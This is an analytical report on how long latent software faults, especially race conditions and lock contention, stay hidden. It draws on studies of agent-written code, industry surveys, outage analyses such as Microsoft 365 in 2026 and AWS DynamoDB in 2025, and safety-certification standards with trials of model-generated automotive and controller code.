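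A fairer method observes each year's code for the same length of time. If a researcher counted only the faults found within two years of the code being written, the project in the example would score six for both years. Survival analysis, which Xia and Miller used, as did Rahman and colleagues, also includes unchanged lines for as long as they were observed. In Xia and Miller's raw data, 75.8% of agent lines were still unchanged at the end, compared with 65.6% of human lines. Agent lines were younger on average and so had had less time to change, which means these figures alone don't show an advantage for agents. The method works for line changes because researchers can count the lines that remain unchanged, but they have no such count for undiscovered faults.

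The same bias may affect *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which reports a significant fall between the second and third quarters in the share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs. The paper suggests that agents and their users may have improved, but there had also been less time for anyone to discover bugs in the later pull requests.

### How long timing faults last in Linux

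Among the kernel bugs that Qu collected, race conditions lasted longer than any other type in her comparison:

| Type of bug | Number | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 1,188 | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Use of memory after its release | 2,963 | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Deadlock | 1,683 | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
| All bugs | 125,183 | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |

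Deadlocks may be found sooner because a frozen machine is hard to overlook, while a race can leave a wrong value that nobody notices. Qu's races and deadlocks together average 3.4 years, close to the 1,258 days (about 3.4 years) that Gong and colleagues measured for concurrency faults. Some of that agreement is luck, since deadlocks make up more than half of Qu's total but only a quarter of the sample Gong and colleagues used. Qu also sorted bugs by keywords in the commit messages, whereas Gong and colleagues read each fix.

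These faults also take more work to repair. In the sample that Gong and colleagues studied, the average repair added 21 lines and changed 3.3 functions, compared with 11 lines and 2 functions for kernel bugs in general. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Qu describes a bug introduced in 2006, when a developer fixed a deadlock in the kernel's networking code. The fix could make the kernel count one user of a record twice, so that it never released the record's memory. The bug remained in the kernel for 19 years, and reproducing the failure required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

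Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed each change for 30 days, and Xia and Miller followed theirs for at most 13 months. If race conditions in agents' code last as long as those in the kernel, most would still be undetected when either study ended. A busy web service might expose them much sooner than a rarely used driver, but neither study reports timing faults separately.

### Figures from industry

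Companies that run software see failures that public repositories do not record, but most of the widely quoted figures come from firms that sell a remedy. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) collects three of these figures. *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (Help Net Security) describes the New Relic survey, and *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo.

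| Publisher | What it sells | Main result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | automated code review | 10.83 issues per AI pull request, 6.45 per human one | alerts |
| Faros AI | tools that measure engineering teams | incidents per pull request up 242.7% in teams that use AI heavily | recorded failures |
| DORA, a Google research programme | Google sells cloud services and AI models | more AI use goes with less stable delivery | mainly survey answers |
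| New Relic | monitoring software | close to twice as many critical runtime issues in AI code | survey answers |
| Undo | debugging tools | 81% of leaders report an AI-linked incident in six months | survey answers |

CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found 1.7 times as many issues in the average AI pull request as in the average human one. It counted problems that a reviewer would raise, some of which might never cause a failure. The averages also depend on the size of the pull requests. Woodruff remarks that AI pull requests are often several times bigger than human ones. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were 1.7 times as long, the rate of issues per line would be the same. Woodruff doesn't report how CodeRabbit determined who wrote each pull request, and hidden AI use can blur the comparison.

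Faros AI's figure, which covers about 22,000 developers, comes closest to counting failures. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to 3.4 times the earlier rate. But Faros AI compared teams by how much they used AI, so the figure does not show that machine-written code caused the incidents. Teams that adopted AI quickly may also have been releasing new products or reorganising. The DORA result is also a correlation between adoption and stability, although Google has little commercial reason to exaggerate it.

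In the New Relic survey, technology leaders rated AI code above their own staff's code at review, citing its clean structure and consistent style. They also reported that production incidents had risen over the past year. This fits the idea that faults are harder to see in tidy code. Help Net Security lists concurrency among the areas where the weaknesses appear. But both findings are the leaders' opinions, and the survey compares AI code with peer-reviewed human code. Most teams said they often released AI code without checking it line by line, and human code released the same way might have caused just as many incidents.

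Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, and 81% reported at least one incident involving AI code. A company with many incidents will probably have at least one of this kind even if its AI code is no worse than its human code. Suppose a company has eight incidents in six months, models wrote a fifth of its code, and incidents are equally likely in all code. The chance that at least one involves machine-written code is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. Undo did not also count incidents in human code, so its survey cannot show that AI code was worse.

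### Worse code, more code or less review

If failures have increased, models may be writing worse code, or simply more of it, or people may be reviewing it less carefully. All three can produce the same number of incidents. Suppose a team used to let 10 faults a month into production and now lets in 30:

| | Lines written | Faults written | Share caught in review | Faults in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
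| Before | 10,000 | 40 | 75% | 10 |
| Worse code | 10,000 | 120 | 75% | 30 |
| More code | 30,000 | 120 | 75% | 30 |
| Less review | 10,000 | 40 | 25% | 30 |

The remedy depends on the cause. A better model would help in the case shown in the second row, and more reviewers would help in the last. In the third, the team may be content with 30 faults if it also has three times as much useful software.

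Dividing faults by lines of code tests whether machine-written code has more faults only because there is more of it. Xia and Miller in effect did this by comparing agent and human lines within the same projects, so volume alone cannot explain the 51% higher bug-fix rate they found for agent lines. Volume could still contribute indirectly, because a team with three times as much code to read may spend a third of the time on each line.

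It is hard to tell whether problems in machine-written code arise because the code is worse or because it gets less review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. At Faros AI's high-adoption teams, median review time rose about fivefold, but that could equally reflect long queues or careful reading. Across 177 projects, Xia and Miller found that for every extra 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review, a project's agent-written lines changed about 6% faster relative to its human-written lines.

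This is the most direct evidence for the review explanation, but it is weak. The outcome counts every kind of change, including new features as well as bug fixes, and the result is barely statistically significant. All six project characteristics together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller's table shows faster changes to agent code in projects that edited tests more often, which contradicts their statement that weaker testing was also associated with faster changes.

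Better records would settle some of this. For each incident, a company could trace the fault to the change that introduced it, then record who or what wrote the change, how long it was, how long it had been in use and who had reviewed it. To calculate a rate, the company would need the same details for changes that caused no incident. It could also give outside inspectors a random sample of new changes, with the authors' names removed, to measure the code before review affects it.

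An experiment would be even more convincing. A company could randomly assign suitable tasks to people or agents, then randomly assign each finished change to a light or thorough review. If agents' changes caused more failures per task even after thorough review, the likely reason would be that their code was worse. If they caused more failures only after light review, it would mean that reviewers catch the extra faults when they have time. A few months might be enough to observe failures from ordinary bugs. For timing faults, the company would also have to run a race detector or a controlled scheduler on every change, because waiting for failures could take years.

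## Incident reports: how hidden faults were traced

After a serious outage, engineers usually do a root cause analysis, which traces the failure back to the fault and explains why nobody caught it earlier. A good analysis also shows what triggered the hidden fault, which repository records seldom do. Published analyses are a biased sample, though, because companies investigate the faults that did the most damage and usually write the public account themselves.

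### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Microsoft 365, the set of office services that includes Exchange Online, has about 430 million users, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). In Britain, the outage disrupted hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services. Some operations did not go ahead, and some staff went back to paper records.

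The fault was in the gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on to the services behind them. In July, Microsoft began releasing a fix made specifically for these servers. The fix had a fault that caused lock contention inside a Windows process. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), this fault was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used, so standard Windows installations did not have it. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote in a summary on X that the release spread worldwide over several weeks, "during which time no issues were observed". ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes this statement but also contradicts it by saying that Microsoft first observed the problem in July.

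The times below, in UTC, come from IBTimes Australia and El Cronista (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins to release the fix |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams, the chat and meeting service, moves its traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online |
| 16:20 | users begin to lose access |
| 19:20 | engineers conclude that the problem is missing servers, not a spike in traffic |
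| 13 November, 07:20 | engineers have reversed the change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | the main disruption ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The gateway was handling the extra Teams traffic with nearly 14% of its capacity out of service, while North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says this combination is normal and would have caused no disruption without the fault. Microsoft's systems also moved more Teams traffic than necessary. Clubic's *Après la panne d'Outlook* explains that a routing problem in the eastern United States led them to move traffic from the whole world.

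Microsoft's accounts of the missing 14% differ. Lamanna attributed it to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while the final report attributes it to "planned maintenance". Lamanna also wrote that the servers were due to return to service through routine maintenance, which may explain the change of wording. The difference affects what lessons to draw from the outage, because a team can postpone planned maintenance when traffic shifts.

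### Why the load tests missed the contention

Microsoft had tested the July fix under load, but Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores. A simple model shows how a more powerful computer can perform worse.

Suppose that each request needs 200 microseconds of processor time and holds a shared lock for 10 of them. The lock then limits the server to 100,000 requests a second, however many cores it has:

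| Cores | Most requests a second the processor can handle | Most requests a second the lock allows |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| 64 | 320,000 | 100,000 |

On the 16-core machine, the processor reaches its limit before the lock does. A load test would show an unremarkable maximum of about 80,000 requests a second and no sign of trouble with the lock. The team might then expect the 64-core machine to handle four times as many. If that machine receives 160,000 requests a second, its queue grows by about 60,000 every second.

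Each waiting request uses memory, and threads that repeatedly check whether the lock is free also use processor time. This would fit Constantin's account, in which the contention exhausted both. Real locks can perform worse than the model because passing a lock between many cores also takes time.

The timing faults described earlier have a small chance of causing a failure on every run, so more runs eventually expose them. In this model, by contrast, failure is almost impossible below a certain load and almost certain above it. Another million tests on small machines would have found nothing, but one test on the right machine with the right traffic might have exposed the fault. For the same reason, three months of worldwide use showed only that the traffic had stayed below the limit. The Linux change that Gong and colleagues described, probably written by people, followed the same pattern.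 It helped programs with up to 20 threads but slowed those with hundreds.

Most of the tools in the earlier sections would not have helped either. A race detector reports nothing if every thread takes the lock correctly. A model checker looks for states that break a rule, and a long queue may not break any.

Microsoft plans to include its newest many-core servers in the load tests and to use traffic closer to what customers generate, according to ITHome's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026). These changes should catch this kind of fault, as long as Microsoft keeps adding new hardware to the tests.

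### How one server's failure reached the others

When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's systems send its users to other servers, which normally prevents an interruption. On 12 November, this rerouting spread the failure because the "same amount of load was spread across fewer servers", according to Lamanna, quoted in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*.

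If 14 of 100 identical servers are out of service, the other 86 each carry about 16% more traffic than usual. With 60 left, each carries 67% more, and with 20 left, five times the usual amount. Each failure therefore makes the next more likely. In the incident, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Lamanna's summary applies the 80% figure to the whole fleet, while El Cronista applies it to North America.

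Spare servers offer little protection against a fault that every server shares, just as a vote among programs fails when most of them contain the same mistake. Microsoft did have some protection because it runs two gateway systems that it designed to differ from each other. Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could move to the other system and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not. This is modest evidence for separately designed backups, although the earlier move of Teams between the same two systems had helped to start the outage.

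Microsoft also divides the gateway into thousands of units and several regions to keep a failure in one from reaching the others. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that this isolation failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. That issue may have been a second latent fault. Isolation does little in normal operation, so a fault in it may go unnoticed until something else fails. Microsoft plans to give different services separate pools of servers in the first quarter of 2027.

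### Finding the fault and removing it

Engineers looking for the cause of a failure usually start by checking what changed recently. In this incident, doing so led to the triggers rather than the fault. In an early post on X, Microsoft blamed a previous network capacity upgrade whose effects had surfaced after a recent network change. The company did not identify the July fix until later.

The investigation was also disorganised. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* reports that another executive, Amanda Silver, compared it to a "fog of war" in a memo. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats and struggled to keep track of their theories and decisions, partly because the diagnostic data was scattered across several systems. They took three hours to establish that the main problem was the missing servers rather than a surge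 in traffic.

Microsoft normally limits the damage from a bad change by releasing it to a few servers first, switching it off with a setting called a feature flag, or rolling it back. Lamanna wrote that these methods "were unable to quickly revert the change" because the fault was several months old. Releasing to a few servers first helps only if the fault causes a failure during that period, and this one caused none at any stage of the release. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the affected code to its earlier state.

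They then had to install the update on servers that had stopped responding. According to El Cronista, this meant taking each one out of service, restarting it, installing the update, restarting it again and returning it to use. Nearly nine hours passed between the first partial reversal and the end of the main disruption.

The waiting traffic made this harder. If one server comes back while most of the others are down, it receives requests normally spread among many servers and fails again. Engineers treated large blocks of servers at once, in some cases more than half a region, as iTnews reports, probably so that the returning servers could share the requests. Microsoft is also working on load shedding, in which a system refuses some requests so it can keep handling the rest.

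Clubic points out that the final report's summary says no email was lost, but a later passage says some messages to personal mailboxes expired undelivered. These mailboxes had been inactive for more than 30 days, and the senders received a failure notice. The contradiction has nothing to do with the lock, but it shows that even a final report's summary may not settle a question the investigation addressed only in passing.

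### What Microsoft ruled out about AI

Reports differ on how broadly Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause. The most direct statement is Microsoft's early post on X, quoted by IBTimes Australia, which attributed the outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Other publications paraphrase Microsoft more narrowly. Reuters and Gulf News' *Hidden defect left over 80% of affected gateway servers unresponsive* report that it ruled out AI agents, while El Cronista and Veja's *O código vermelho da Microsoft para rever processos internos após falha histórica* report that it ruled out AI tools.

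These phrases may not mean the same thing. A denial about AI agents most naturally means that no agent was acting on the servers or changing their settings when the trouble started. A denial about AI tools could also mean that no programmer used a chatbot to write the July fix, but it could just as easily refer only to the software that ran the gateway.

Microsoft's denial on X seems broad enough to cover everything, including the July fix, but its timing makes it weaker evidence about that fix. The same post blamed the network capacity upgrade. If Microsoft had not yet traced the fault to the July fix, it could not have checked who or what wrote the faulty lines. The later reports repeat the denial without explaining how Microsoft reached that conclusion.

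It is therefore unknown whether a person wrote the whole fix, accepted a few lines from a model, or asked an agent for the entire change. Microsoft could probably find out from its own records, if they reliably mark machine-written lines. Until it does, the outage is good evidence of how a fault can stay hidden, but not of whether machines and people make different faults.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

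A year earlier, a race condition caused another large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of servers.

AWS explained the failure in its own summary. One program regularly draws up a plan that lists the right addresses. Three copies of a second program, called enactors, work independently to put the plans into effect, so that the system survives if one copy fails. Each enactor first checks that its plan is newer than the last one. On the night of 19 October, one of them was unusually slow, and the steps fell in this order:

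| Slow enactor | Fast enactor | Addresses in use |
|---|---|---|
| checks that its plan is newer than the last | | an earlier plan |
| waits | applies a much newer plan | the newer plan |
| applies its own plan, which is now old | begins to clear away old plans | the old plan |
| | deletes the old plan | none |

The slow enactor's check was correct when made but out of date by the time the enactor acted. This is an atomicity violation, like the lost deposit, but between two programs instead of two threads. It left DynamoDB's name in the affected region without any addresses and the system in a state that the enactors could not repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

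AWS engineers traced the trouble to the DNS records within an hour and restored them in under three. Other services took until the following afternoon to recover fully. AWS switched off the two programs worldwide while it corrected the race condition.

The system ran three enactors for reliability, but the race could occur only because there was more than one. A usual remedy for such faults is to combine the check and the change in one step, so that an older plan cannot replace a newer one. The kind of race detector described earlier would probably have missed the problem, because it monitors memory within one program. Deterministic simulation is better suited to finding it, since a simulator can delay one enactor for any length of time. The AWS summary does not discuss whether a person or a model wrote the code.

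### Two older faults that engineers learned to reproduce

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Early that afternoon, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without warning the operators. For more than an hour, they did not know that their screens had stopped showing new alarms, while overloaded power lines sagged into trees and shut down. The official investigation also blamed untrimmed trees and poor preparation for the blackout, but the software fault left the operators less time to respond.

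General Electric, which supplied the software, traced the failure to a race condition. Two processes could write to the same data at once, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. When the server running it failed, a backup server took over its work and failed within about 13 minutes.

GE took weeks to find the fault. Its engineers reproduced the failure only after adding delays to the code, which gave the two processes more time to collide. The company estimated that the software had run for more than three million hours at various sites without this failure. If the failure occurred on average once every three million hours, ordinary testing would need to run for about nine million hours, or a thousand years on a single machine, to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

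The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and published their account in 1993. A hidden fault depended on how quickly the operator worked. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction completed within that time. The machine then fired the much stronger beam meant for X-rays without the equipment that should have been in its path.

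The manufacturer of the Therac-25 could not reproduce the failure at first. The hospital's physicist and the operator practised the same sequence of keys until they could trigger it, and found that it happened only when they typed fast, so slow, careful testing would have missed it. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but its separate safety circuits shut the machine off before anybody was hurt.

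To bring two events close enough together to collide, GE's engineers slowed the program down, and the staff in Tyler had the operator work faster. A controlled scheduler now does this automatically. The Tyler staff could also rely on the operator's exact memory of what she had typed, which no tool provides.

### Outages with machine-written code

There are far fewer detailed accounts of failures in code that models are known to have written. One of the clearest comes from Sketch.dev, a company that makes a coding agent. In 2025, it described an outage that followed a large reorganisation of its own code. A model had moved a passage from one file to another and had changed a single word on the way, from `break` to `continue`. This simplified example shows why the word matters:

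```
for morePages() {
    err := loadNextPage()
    if err != nil {
        log.Println(err)
        break
    }
}
```

If a page fails to load, `break` ends the loop, while `continue` makes the program try again immediately. If the error persists, the program retries forever and uses up the processor. The two versions behave identically when every page loads, so the difference only shows up in a test where a page fails to load.

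Programmers often confuse `break` and `continue`, but the mistake is unusual in moved code. A person normally moves code by cutting and pasting it, which leaves every character unchanged. A model without such a command has to write the passage out again token by token, and may introduce a change at any token. Reviewers may skim moved code because they expect it to be identical. Many review tools make the change harder to see by showing the old passage as deleted in one file and the new one as added in another.

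The case therefore supports the claim that machine errors can occur where a reviewer would not expect a human one, though a single case cannot show how often this happens. A simple protection is to use a tool that compares a moved passage with the original and marks every difference. An agent with a copy-and-paste command would not need to rewrite the passage.

It is less certain who wrote the faulty code in FuzzingBrain, the bug finder mentioned earlier that had a deadlock and a conflict over files. Models helped write more than 90% of its code, so if faults were spread evenly, any given fault would probably be in code they helped write. But timing faults often involve two passages of code, which may have different authors.

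Amazon has made a more specific denial than Microsoft. After press reports linked some of its early 2026 outages to AI, the company issued a correction stating that none of them involved AI-written code. This is a company's statement about its own failures, and its accuracy depends on how well Amazon can recognise machine-written code. It also doesn't rule out that AI contributed in other ways, since an agent with permission to change a running system can cause an outage with one bad command, even if people wrote all the software.

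The table compares the six cases for which there is enough detail:

| Case | Time hidden | Trigger | Why tests missed it | How people found it | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | more than three months | extra traffic, missing servers and peak use | small test machines and different traffic | investigation during the outage | unknown |
| AWS DynamoDB, 2025 | not stated | one enactor ran unusually slowly | needed a long delay between a check and a change | engineers traced missing DNS records | unknown |
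| 2003 blackout | more than three million hours of use | two processes wrote to the same data at once | extremely rare timing | weeks of tests with added delays | people, certain |
| Therac-25, Tyler | years, counting the earlier model | a correction within about eight seconds | testers typed too slowly | staff repeated the operator's keystrokes | people, certain |
| Sketch.dev, 2025 | short | an error inside a loop | harmless unless an error occurred | engineers traced it to the moved code | model, according to the company |
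| FuzzingBrain deadlock | a few hours of a trial round | continuous running | not stated | developers investigated a frozen service | model likely, not confirmed |

The faults in the last two rows were found much sooner than those in the two rows above them, but this does not mean that machine-written faults are easier to find. Models had written large amounts of production code for only a year or two when these accounts appeared, so the comparison is censored in the same way as the Linux records. Both accounts also come from small teams that chose to describe how they used models. A larger company has less reason to publish that a machine-written line caused an outage, and it may never find out if its records do not distinguish machine-written code from human-written code.

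## Safety-critical software: what certification can and cannot show

Makers of aircraft, brakes, infusion pumps and chemical plants have to show that their software is safe enough before it is used. In certification, a regulator or an outside assessor examines the maker's evidence and decides whether to accept it. For the most critical software, that evidence cannot include a measured failure rate, because the necessary tests would take too long to run.

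### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of civil aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in each critical system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in any given critical system over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the target is not excessive. The target formally excludes software faults, which they consider unreasonable when engineers quantify the other risks.

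By the 3/*p* rule, a team that wanted 95% confidence in this rate would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one system. Testing 10,000 copies day and night would still take 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. At that rate, a single system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure.

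Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a program that has never failed will continue to work. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program, they derive this chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure:

`t0 / (t0 + t)`

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, which is far too low for an airliner. Even after a billion hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of running for another billion without one.

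Finding and repairing faults during testing helps less and less as the program improves. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. After each repair, only another long run without failure can show that no new fault has appeared. A team that asks an agent to rewrite a function therefore loses much of the value of its earlier test hours.

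Voting among several versions does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures were independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 90 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of a failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, and the team would have to measure it by running the whole system.

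The limit is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Suppose a reactor's emergency shutdown must fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it is needed. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that claim, and it is feasible to run that many. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure reliability where they can, because those who only follow a standard may miss ways to reduce risk.

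### What the four standards require

For most critical software, engineers rely instead on evidence about how they developed it. Four standards define much of this work: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62304 for medical devices, and IEC 61508 for industrial control and other safety systems. Engineers first grade the software by the harm a failure could cause, and a higher grade requires more evidence.

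Traceability is a central part of that evidence. For example, a jet engine's thrust reversers redirect its thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. One requirement might be that they deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Under DO-178C, engineers break this down into detailed requirements, link each one to the code that implements it and write tests from the requirements. They must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

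These links can expose code that nobody asked for. A reviewer who checked `sorted(set(names))` against the requirements would find no requirement to remove duplicates.

The standards differ in how they treat testing and timing:

| Standard | Grades, lowest to highest | Test coverage at the highest grade | Example of a duty on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | E to A | modified condition/decision coverage required | reviewers look for tasks that could corrupt each other's data, and for code that could run too long |
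| ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D | the same measure highly recommended | engineers show that programs on one computer cannot disturb each other, for example through deadlock |
| IEC 62304 | A to C | no particular measure | developers check that events happen in the proper order |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to 4 | the same measure highly recommended | designers limit the use of interrupts, which can break into a program at any point |

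All four therefore give engineers some reason to look for timing faults, but somebody still has to find them, by review, analysis or testing.

A good process does not guarantee a good product. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their reliability target. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that the next project will also meet it is 11/12, or 92%. They think this is probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the others in important ways. If the company replaces its programmers with a coding agent, or one model with another, its ten successes may no longer be good evidence about the next project.

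Regulators have long accepted software without complete proof. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a British aviation official, who admitted that his authority had certified the Airbus A320 but could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

### Coverage with two conditions

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. A decision is a true-or-false expression made up of one or more conditions, each of which is itself true or false. Full coverage requires tests that make every condition and every decision come out both true and false, show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself, and use every entry and exit point in the code.

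The rule for the thrust reversers contains one decision with two conditions:

`if on_ground and lever_pulled: deploy_reversers()`

There are four possible combinations:

| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground. These three tests satisfy MC/DC for the decision, so the fourth is unnecessary. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 tests to satisfy MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

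A weaker measure, decision coverage, requires only one true result and one false result. Tests 1 and 4 would be enough, but they would also pass if the programmer had written `or` instead of `and`. Test 2 or test 3 would reveal that mistake.

Now suppose that one thread makes this decision while another updates the two inputs. The aircraft touches down and bounces, and the pilot pulls the lever while it is back in the air:

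| Decision thread | Input thread | On the ground | Lever pulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads "on the ground": yes | | yes | no |
| | records the bounce | no | no |
| | records the lever | no | yes |
| reads "lever pulled": yes | | no | yes |
| deploys the reversers | | no | yes |

The two conditions were never true at the same time, but the program read them at different moments and combined an old value with a new one. Only one of the six interleavings of the two reads and two updates has this result. The three MC/DC tests cover 100% of the code and would all pass. Each test sets the inputs before running the decision on a single thread, so the harmful interleaving never occurs.

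Coverage tools also cannot detect missing code, such as the lock needed here to copy both inputs in one protected step. They would not report the unwanted `set` in `sorted(set(names))` either, because every test runs it.

### Trusting the generator or checking its output

Manufacturers already use tools that generate code, for instance by translating a control diagram into C according to fixed rules. They can check this code as if a person had written it, or collect enough evidence about the tool to skip some of those checks. Aviation engineers call the second approach tool qualification, and its main standard is DO-330.

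A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a step in DO-178C and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. The evidence required depends on the harm the tool could do. A generator that could put a fault into the most critical software belongs to the strictest of five levels and needs about as much evidence as the flight software itself. A tool that could only fail to detect a fault usually needs less.

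Qualification makes sense for a code generator that follows fixed rules. Its makers can specify the correct output for every kind of input and test the generator against that specification. The same diagram always produces the same code, so every later project that uses the qualified generator needs less checking.

A language model is much harder to certify because no complete rule defines the right code for a request in ordinary language, and small changes of wording can change the result. This would remain true even if the user froze the version and turned off the randomness so that the same request gave the same code. Ten thousand good answers would support a claim about similar requests but would not show that the next answer is correct.

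Checking the output is therefore the more realistic approach at present. It needs no theory of how the model works, and a company can change models without qualifying each one. The drawback is that people have to check all the code, with the weaknesses that the experiments on reviewers found. A model that reviews the code or writes the tests can usefully add to the required checks, but if it replaces one of them, it may need to be qualified.

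A company could also leave the model unqualified and rely on a smaller tool to check its output. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) have a model draft Java code and pass it to established modelling and verification tools. They see no path to certification for code that people accept with minimal review, but describe the evidence from their own system as a step towards certification. A company using this approach would have to justify its trust in the checking tools and in the specification they use.

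### Trials with car software

Early trials with car software found many errors that a compiler or another routine check would catch. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel and Zolfaghari, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Codex on requests with three levels of detail and reports frequent syntax errors, references to things that did not exist and wrong uses of other software. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) tested five chatbots on code that calculates a checksum, a number that reveals whether data has changed in transmission. According to a later summary in *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), the study checked the code against MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software, and none of the chatbots complied by default.

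In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) got better results when they combined models with static checks, tests and simulation. They used this method to develop an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, and report that the code met the safety requirements. The evidence is limited because it covers only one feature in simulation, but the trial did test how the code behaved.

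Zinovyeva and colleagues had models rewrite 822 functions of production code from AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier, using the functions' requirements and other documentation. Pattern-matching checkers counted broken coding rules in the human and model versions. In C, the human code broke an average of 2.45 rules per function, compared with 1.22 for the best model configuration. In C++, the human code did better, at 0.84 compared with 1.25.

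Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute the models' better result in C to the checkers. Models tend to check every input inside every function. Human programmers often leave out a check when they know the calling code has already made it, and the checkers count the omission as a violation. Unnecessary checks use memory and time on a car's small computer, and make it harder to calculate how long the code could take to run. They also add branches that the coverage tests must reach.

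The researchers did not compile the functions or test whether they worked, but they asked nine AUMOVIO developers to try the system on their own projects for two weeks. One said the code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Several of the nine also ran the checking tool on human-written code.

### Trials with industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that controls equipment such as conveyors and grippers. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs machine-written controller programs in simulated plants, which is a better test than counting broken rules. The simulator moves the equipment in response to the program and sends back the sensor readings.

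Suppose a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the first action has finished. This is an order violation like those in the human baseline of Lu and colleagues, except that it occurs between a program and a machine.

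The benchmark has 100 tasks and 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several functions in one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment. GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, each in a single attempt without tools or feedback:

| Type of task | Average signals per task | Runs completed correctly | Runs that broke a safety rule |
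|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, easy | 9 | 73% | 2% |
| Motion, medium | 20 | 76% | 7% |
| Motion, hard | 128 | 16% | 65% |
| Handling, easy | 8 | 98% | 0% |
| Handling, medium | 17 | 93% | 2% |
| Handling, hard | 58 | 28% | 32% |

None of the other five models did better on the hard tasks. Sharing equipment between jobs is much like sharing memory between threads, so the sharp fall is consistent with the worry about timing. But the hard tasks also have many more signals to read and control, and Kim and colleagues caution that their results do not isolate the effect of sharing. A large task with only one job would help separate the two explanations.

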